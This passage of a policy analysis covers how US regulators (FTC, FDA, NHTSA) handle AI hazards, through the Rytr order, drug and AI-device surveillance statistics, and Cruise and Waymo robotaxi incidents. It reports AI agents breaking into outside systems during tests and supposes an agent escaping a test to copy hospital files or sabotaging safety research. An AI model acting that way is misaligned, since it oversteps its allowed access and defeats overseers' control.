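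The FTC filed its complaint on 19 December 2023. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, a judge entered the order on 26 February 2024. The order came more than eleven years after Rite Aid first deployed the system and more than three years after it stopped using it. Reuters journalists had described the system in July 2020. The order could prevent Rite Aid from starting again, but it did nothing for the customers whom employees had already searched or thrown out. The company was in bankruptcy when it settled, and its last shops closed in October 2025, with over three years of the ban left.

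### Rytr, and a change of commissioners

The case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, moved much faster. One of the assistant's features drafted customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint alleging that the feature gave people the means to deceive consumers and was also unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service that writes reviews or testimonials, and the commissioners made the order final on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

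Ferguson then became chair. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The vote was 2–0. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were by then the only members of the five-seat commission.

The commissioners gave two reasons. First, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review old orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Second, they concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, so in their view it showed neither injury nor a likelihood of injury, and it failed to weigh the product's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of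 pencils, printers and anything else people can use to write a false advertisement.

The legal argument is reasonable, since a complaint about fake reviews is weak without an example of one. But the earlier commissioners had found the same complaint sufficient a year before, on the same facts. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. If so, the agency has given up much of its power to act on new hazards under the "likely to cause" wording.

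The reversal also suggests that developers of general-purpose models would rarely be liable for their customers' misuse. The FTC accepted that a supplier can be liable for customers' deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. But a general-purpose model has many honest uses, and its developer seldom knows what a particular customer plans.

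Ferguson's FTC was still willing to look for hazards it could not yet prove. On 11 September 2025, three months before the Rytr reversal, it ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for and monitored harm to children and teenagers, and how they made money from keeping users engaged. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows such orders without an accusation of wrongdoing. They suit unlisted hazards better than complaints do, because officials can ask what a company has noticed without first defining the harm. But the orders only gather information, and the FTC must bring a separate case or write a rule to make companies change their practices.

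The agency has also used section 5 against other efforts to regulate AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Although section 5's wording has not changed, a company trying to prevent discriminatory outputs would have received very different signals from the FTC in 2023 and in 2026.

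### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating the developers of the most capable AI models. It confirmed this on 30 September, after months of disclosures about AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems during tests. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the best-known of these incidents. The disclosures therefore cannot fully explain why it began. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

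On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

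OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the reports of the subpoenas. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. It also said in its share-offering documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. By the end of October, the FTC had not made a legal charge for either company to answer.

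*The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, discusses Ferguson's public remarks, which are the best clues to the legal theory. On 25 September Ferguson said that officials should try existing consumer protection and product liability law before asking for new powers. He also objected to talking about AI agents as if they were people, since nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. On this view, companies are responsible for their agents.

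That is consistent with his position on Rytr. In the break-ins during tests, the developers were running the agents themselves, so no customer was to blame. But the comparison with a tool fits a novel failure badly, because the agent did something nobody told it to do. The FTC would have to argue that the company was careless in how it confined or supervised the agent, which is close to what the FTC alleged about Rite Aid's supervision of facial recognition.

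Section 5 has an advantage over criminal hacking law here because the FTC does not need to prove intent for either unfairness or deception. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main hacking statute depends on a person *intentionally* accessing a computer, which is hard to show when an agent breaks in unprompted.

The request for marketing documents suggests that the agency is also considering deception. Investigators could compare what the companies told customers about safety with their incident records. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" gives companies a reason to log what their agents do, but those logs also expose them to the problem SeaWorld had with its own incident reports.

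### Harm to people who are not consumers

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital's servers. Neither the hospital nor its patients bought the agent, but the FTC could still argue that the patients are consumers whose private data the developer exposed, and that they couldn't have avoided it. The case would be weaker if the agent entered the servers and took nothing. Engineers would learn as much from that as from a theft, but after Rytr, the agency would have trouble calling it a substantial injury. The developer could also argue that testing agents for dangerous abilities benefits the public.

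Some other harms are even harder to treat as injuries to consumers. The loss of trust in public information that Kolt describes has no obvious consumer victim. An agent that sabotages its developer's safety research might injure nobody outside the company until much later. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases and may be able to broaden the term further, but each expansion risks the kind of reaction that followed its proposal on children's advertising.

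The ban's dependence on a few commissioners matters less because states have similar laws. Eight states sued OpenAI over its chatbot on the same day that the FTC sent its subpoenas. But states also mostly sue after an injury has happened.

### Settlements as guidance

Defenders of this case-by-case approach reply that one settlement can change the behaviour of many firms. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quoted Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya calling the Rite Aid order "a baseline" for what an algorithmic fairness programme should contain. Without waiting for Congress to pass a law, a retailer considering facial recognition could read the complaint and see that it should test the product, train its staff and count false matches.

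Courts have partly accepted this. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, and rejected Wyndham's claim that it had not had fair notice. The judges thought the FTC's earlier complaints could help a company see which practices were risky. They found the settlement orders much less useful, because these contain no admission of liability and mainly set out what one company must do in future.

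The FTC's orders also have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security programme, because it did not say specifically enough what the company had to do. The FTC can therefore bring a case under a duty that names no hazards, but its final order has to name precautions. It can do that for false matches in a shop, where the remedies are familiar. For a failure that nobody yet understands, it would probably have to ban the use altogether or require the company to investigate the problem.

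The guidance also lasts only as long as the commission majority that issued it. A company that read the Rytr order in January 2025 would have had good reason to remove its own review-writing feature. By January 2026, the FTC's position was that offering such a feature had never been a violation.

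## Medicines and AI medical devices: approval followed by surveillance

The FTC usually acts only after a product is on sale, but nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and that it works. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, traces this system to the deaths of more than 100 people who took Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required evidence that a drug works, and it made companies report adverse reactions discovered later.

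A drug trial can reveal a harm before approval even if nobody had listed it as a possible hazard. Researchers record the illnesses that patients develop, expected or not, and compare those patients with others who took a placebo or an older drug. Whether an unforeseen harm shows up depends heavily on how many patients take part.

### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them develops liver failure. If the true risk for each patient is *p*, the chance that one patient escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the risk at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

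(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons. Some surgeons were then claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

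For the trial of 3,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, as many as 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. If the drug injures 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing no case. Even a single case would prove little, since people also get liver failure for other reasons.

The rule also tends to understate risk. It assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial, but trials often leave out pregnant women and people who take several other medicines. And it assumes that any harm would have appeared before the researchers stopped looking, but a one-year trial of any size will not detect a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

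The same arithmetic applies to testing a chatbot. A developer who asks 2,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 667, but only for questions like those in the test. At ten million questions a day, that would still allow up to about 15,000 dangerous answers. Unlike patients taking a drug, some chatbot users also deliberately look for questions that produce bad answers.

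### What turns up after approval

For a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues identified all the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications. The paper's abstract appears in a library blog post by katheride, in *Hot Topics*.

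Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32 percent) had at least one such event. The median delay between approval and a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases, then, the FDA responded to a newly discovered danger by telling doctors and patients about it, and the drug stayed on sale.

The 32 percent depends partly on how hard the regulator looks for problems, so it can't be read as an error rate for approval. The differences between drugs are more informative. Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, and among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. But they were less than half as frequent among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Speed alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the quick reviews may have gone to easier cases.

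In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (February 2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found later safety actions for 130 of them, or 23 percent. They mainly wanted to know whether a 2007 law had made a difference by strengthening the FDA's surveillance and its power to demand further studies. After accounting for differences between the drugs, they found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action, although the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 among drugs with a safety action in their first five years. Drugs for rare diseases took roughly eight times as long to reach a first action, with a wide margin of error, as the rule of three would predict if few people take them.

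*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, after a median of 2.2 years. This percentage is higher than Downing's, but the two are not comparable because Downing's study did not count additions to the ordinary warnings on the label.

A drug can stay on the market for years after its harms are first reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that were eventually withdrawn somewhere in the world. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of an adverse reaction was 4 years, and the median time from launch to the first withdrawal was 10 years. Both delays have been getting shorter.

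### Finding a harm that nobody suspected

After approval, the FDA relies partly on reports of adverse events. Manufacturers must report the events they learn of, and doctors and patients may report them too. Gailmard and colleagues point out that this lets the agency watch for risks without specifying them beforehand. A doctor describes what happened to a patient, and the report gets a standard medical term.

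The reports don't tell analysts how many people took the drug, or how many fell ill without anyone reporting it, so they cannot calculate a rate of harm. But they can ask whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this comparison with the Yellow Card database, Britain's collection of suspected drug reactions. Here is an invented example, with a new arthritis drug and hearing loss:

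| | Reports of hearing loss | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.05/0.01 = 5

Hearing loss makes up five times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. Evans and colleagues treated a drug and a reaction as a signal if the pair had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 between these shares, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 63. A computer can repeat the calculation for every drug and every reaction, so it would flag hearing loss even if nobody had thought to look for it.

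Most flags do not reveal a new side effect. Evans and colleagues tried the method on the 15 recently launched drugs with the most reports, and it produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects and 13 percent probably came from the illness being treated. The other 17 percent, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. Flagging known side effects showed that the method could find real ones.

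Doctors and patients also leave many events unreported. This does not affect the ratio if the same share of events, say a tenth, reaches the database for every drug and reaction. But uneven reporting can distort it. If a newspaper story about hearing loss leads doctors to report more cases, the ratio rises even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

A signal can also disappear. If the arthritis drug also causes nausea and 1,600 reports of that arrive, hearing loss accounts for only 20 reports out of 2,000, or 1 percent, and the ratio falls to 1, even though 20 people have still lost their hearing. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks in elderly patients, a doctor may never suspect the drug, because elderly patients have heart attacks anyway.

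### Scanning thousands of diagnoses at once

Ordinary medical records avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to suspect the drug for a diagnosis to enter a patient's file. But an analyst who checks 5,000 diagnoses in those records, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, should expect about 250 false alarms from a harmless drug. The analyst also doesn't know how broadly to look, since a drug might damage one heart valve, all the valves or the heart in general.

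Tree-based scanning deals with both difficulties. Martin Kulldorff of Harvard proposed it in 2003, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*. In the procedure that *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes, analysts arrange all diagnoses in a tree, with related ones close together. A single leaf might be paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, and one of the largest branches is diseases of the digestive system. Software then checks every leaf and branch for an excess of cases among people taking the drug.

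In the simplest version, each branch gets a score based on *c*, the number of cases observed, and *e*, the number expected for people of the same age and sex:

score = *c* × ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*), if *c* is greater than *e*

A branch with 30 cases where 15 were expected scores 5.8. A branch with 6 cases where 3 were expected scores only 1.2, because chance can more easily double a small number. To correct for testing so many branches, the software generates thousands of artificial datasets in which the drug does nothing and records each dataset's highest branch score. A branch in the real data counts as a signal only if its score exceeds the highest scores from at least 95 percent of the artificial datasets.

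*Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* reports a test of the method on selected antifungal and diabetes drugs, using the records of three million members of American health plans. Of 732 groups of diseases, 24 had a significant excess, and these fell into ten categories. Five of the ten were known side effects. An excess that is not a known side effect is only a possible one, because the disease being treated may have caused it. Diabetes, for example, can itself damage the eyes and kidneys.

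Tree-based scanning is much more sensitive than a trial because it covers many more people. With 500,000 people taking a product, it has at least a 98 percent chance of detecting one extra case per 10,000, or 50 extra cases in total, according to *Statistical Power for Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data Mining*. In a trial of 3,000 people, the same risk would produce an average of 0.3 extra cases. The FDA has been using the method in routine surveillance, according to its Sentinel Initiative, and analysts can screen several thousand outcomes together.

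Nobody has to name the suspected harm first, but doctors have already named all the diseases on the tree, so only the link between the drug and the disease is unlisted. Carpenter and colleagues stress this advantage of medicine. AI has no comparably complete tree of the things that can go wrong, and no equivalent of a medical record for each user.

### Clearing an AI device by comparison with an older one

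The FDA already regulates AI products that count as medical devices. It had authorised 950 of them by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), and more than 1,200 by July 2025, according to TechTarget. They include software that reads scans and software that helps identify bacteria.

AI medical devices usually face a much lighter approval process than drugs. Nearly all of them reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The maker does not have to test the device on new patients and track the results. This is reasonable for a slightly different blood-pressure cuff, but it is a weaker check on software that could fail in ways the older device could not, because comparing the two gives no reason to test for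 those failures.

Unlike the chemical in an approved drug, software also changes after clearance. The FDA therefore lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and how they might affect safety. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, and TechTarget describes it as a way to simplify approval as demand for AI devices grew.

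This loosening is sensible up to a point, because a company that must reapply for every improvement may leave a known fault in place. But a plan covers only the changes the company foresaw. Changes also weaken the evidence from earlier use. 50,000 patients using the old version without harm is weaker evidence for the safety of a retrained version, and after a large enough change the *n* in the rule of three goes back to zero.

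### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall often means that the maker corrects a device rather than removing it. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

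Seventy-nine of the recalls, or 43 percent, came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. But between 96 and 97 percent of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, and a few devices with several recalls each account for much of the high figure. However, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that were more than three years old.

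Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

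They also found that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and they wonder whether investors push these companies to launch too early. That is possible, but the analysis did not adjust for how many units each company had sold. A company with a product in thousands of hospitals has many more chances to hear about a fault, and perhaps more staff to deal with it. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

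A newer study found fewer recalls and weaker evidence linking them to missing clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until the end of August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices known to lack a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But after adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated effect of missing study information was consistent with no effect. The clearest pattern was that devices combining software with hardware had more than four times the recall hazard of software alone. Software alone may be safer, or companies may correct it with updates they do not label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

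The median time from authorisation to recall in this study was 458 days. That is much shorter than the 4.2 years for drugs, but the comparison overstates the difference because many of the devices had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

Ren and colleagues also matched each device to adverse-event reports in the United States and to safety notices from makers in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no match in either source. Matching by name will have missed some matches, but the public surveillance records apparently contained no warning about roughly half of the devices with a fault serious enough for a recall. Among devices with reports, problems with how people used the device had one of the strongest links to recall, though again with a wide margin of error.

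### Why reports about broken hardware miss drift, bias and bad advice

The American reports go into a database called MAUDE. A 1995 regulation requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days. Even a malfunction that harmed no one must be reported if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, accounted for 594 of the reports. They were not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may have been unusually careful about reporting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used each device. Another product, which relays heart monitor alarms to hospital staff, had only two reports, both of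 a failure to send an emergency alert.

Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters especially for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

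Even complete reports could be misleading. Two were classified as deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but the relatives who called the company had not blamed the device. In another case, a patient got a reassuring result from a heart analysis, then had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury and later traced the mistake to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues learned this only by reading the written descriptions, which they thought could not yet feasibly be analysed on a large scale. Today's language models could probably do much of that analysis, although they could not supply a missing date.

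Better forms would not solve the larger problem, which is that the whole system was designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants, where one broken device can produce one identifiable event. Much of what goes wrong with AI is visible only across many patients. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may be working correctly, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, even though no single doctor has an event to report.

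Drift is similar. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital uses a tool trained on young men for older ones. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, so the same test results no longer mean the same thing. In either case, the software can still run as designed. If its error rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, a doctor who uses it on 20 patients a month will see about two mistakes instead of one, and could easily blame the extra one on bad luck.

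Bias can go unnoticed in the same way, since a device may perform well on average but badly for one group. A skin cancer tool that looks for contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could give too many false alarms for pale patients. Detecting this bias requires a comparison of similar patients with different skin tones, which a report about one patient does not provide.

Bad advice may also go unrecorded because people work around it. If doctors find a triage tool useless, they may stop looking at it without telling the manufacturer. Advice may also be correct but hard to understand, so doctors could make frequent mistakes even with a tool that works perfectly. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that expresses diabetes risk as log odds, which most people cannot easily turn into a probability.

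The researchers propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates when they substantially change a model's training data or when its conditions of use change. The updates would also cover checks for unstable results, and the FDA could ask for performance by demographic group. Another option is a label, like those on food, that shows which patients the makers trained and tested the device on. Both are useful, but, as the researchers accept, a manufacturer cannot report a change it does not know about. A hospital often knows before the manufacturer does that its patients have changed. Someone would still have to compare the device's answers regularly with the patients' eventual diagnoses to detect the effect.

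### A reporting system designed for AI

Gailmard and colleagues want to extend adverse-event reporting from medicine to AI in general, partly for practical reasons. An FDA-style AI regulator would need a large staff, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. A reporting system would cost less, show regulators which harms are actually happening, and reduce their dependence on what companies choose to disclose.

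They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compared the design of 11 such systems. From this they derive a proposal with two tiers:

- **Mandatory reports** would at first cover only narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". The duty would fall mainly on the core developers, who know most about how their systems fail.
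- **Voluntary reports** would cover less severe harms, and could come from users and from companies that build on someone else's model.

Regulators would review the definitions regularly and could widen them later. Reports would go through existing systems where possible, so a report of a medical device failure would still go to the FDA. The proposal also borrows from aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA are protected from some penalties. Without such protection, reports could hurt the companies that write them, as SeaWorld's did.

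Starting narrowly avoids a flood of trivial reports, but it makes the mandatory tier another list of hazards, though a fairly broad one. "Emergent malicious behavior" could cover an agent that deceives its users in a new way, but not a chatbot that gradually makes lonely people lonelier, which is neither malicious nor sudden. Reports of that harm would be voluntary, and Gailmard and colleagues themselves note that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting and incomplete information.

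Drug regulators instead accept a very large number of reports and use statistics to sort them, as with the 481 signals from Britain. An AI regulator could do the same only if reporters described events in consistent terms and identified the model version, because both are needed to fill in the two-by-two table.

A narrow reporting duty could also cover events because they are new. The FDA sorts adverse events partly by whether they are unexpected, meaning not previously observed or documented. An AI law could require developers to report any serious event that their published risk assessment did not describe. Developers might respond by writing longer and vaguer risk assessments, so a regulator would have to insist on specific descriptions. The mandatory incident-reporting laws for frontier models instead mostly list the events that developers must report.

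## Driverless cars: crash reports, recalls and permits

American regulators probably watch driverless taxis more closely than any other AI product in public use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of their crashes and can order recalls. It does not approve new cars before sale, but some states require a permit to operate a driverless one, and California has used this power most forcefully.

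### Crash reports, the defect standard and permits

NHTSA issued its standing general order on crash reports in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. For driverless cars, there are two deadlines:

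- The company has five days from hearing of the crash if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another exposed road user.
- It has until the 15th of the following month for other crashes that caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Cheaper crashes count too if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

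The original order required companies to report serious crashes within 24 hours. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 version significantly eases some obligations. Late or untruthful reports can still cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million.

A company's duty to report a crash does not depend on the cause, so it extends to crashes caused by failures nobody has imagined. But the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death, so companies do not have to report near misses or traffic violations under it.

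The recall power is broader. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment with a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. The law does not list such defects, and driving software counts as equipment. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies usually start one themselves. In April 2026 an empty car run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, slowed for a flooded road and then kept going. That one event led Waymo to restrict its cars' operations the same day and decide on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

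California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. It can suspend or restrict a permit immediately if it finds a danger to the public.

### The detail that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

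The crash plainly met the reporting trigger, and Cruise filed a report the next day. That report described the impact but omitted the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise employees also met regulators and tried to show them the video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that connection problems may have interrupted the video and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees knew about it by then.

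The California DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars on 7 November.

The fines came much later and were small. California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, fined Cruise $112,500, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and federal prosecutors imposed $500,000 for a false report meant to influence an investigation. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

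Testing would have been unlikely to find this failure. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven only about 5 million miles. For failures this rare, regulators depend on a full account of the first case, but the company that must write it has strong reasons to leave things out.

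### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 Waymo's cars started to break this rule after a software update. Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, without this problem. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way.

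Outsiders first noticed the problem in Atlanta, where the television station WXIA aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason and lists no reports from the manufacturer.

Waymo's own monitoring had already picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on. In October, its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The standing order did not require Waymo to report any of this because the cars had hit nothing.

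Most of the outside evidence came from Austin, Texas. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and that Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

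Once NHTSA had opened an investigation, it could ask about much more than crashes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), the agency asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus and how Waymo had learned of each incident. It also demanded video of incidents that Waymo did not have to report under the standing order.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the cause and the promised remedy on the public record, where NHTSA could check them.

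According to School Bus Fleet, the Austin district reported five violations even after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

A later case had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident from the video evidence. Waymo had fixed the software's tendency to clear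 the way for buses, but that fix could not prevent the worker's error. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the problem may have mostly ended before the inquiry began, although Waymo's cars could have committed violations without being cited.

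Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January, one was a Waymo and five had human drivers. After the November update, Waymo said its cars now did better than humans in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could be true, but to check it NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, which is one of the numbers it requested.

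### Closed freeway lanes

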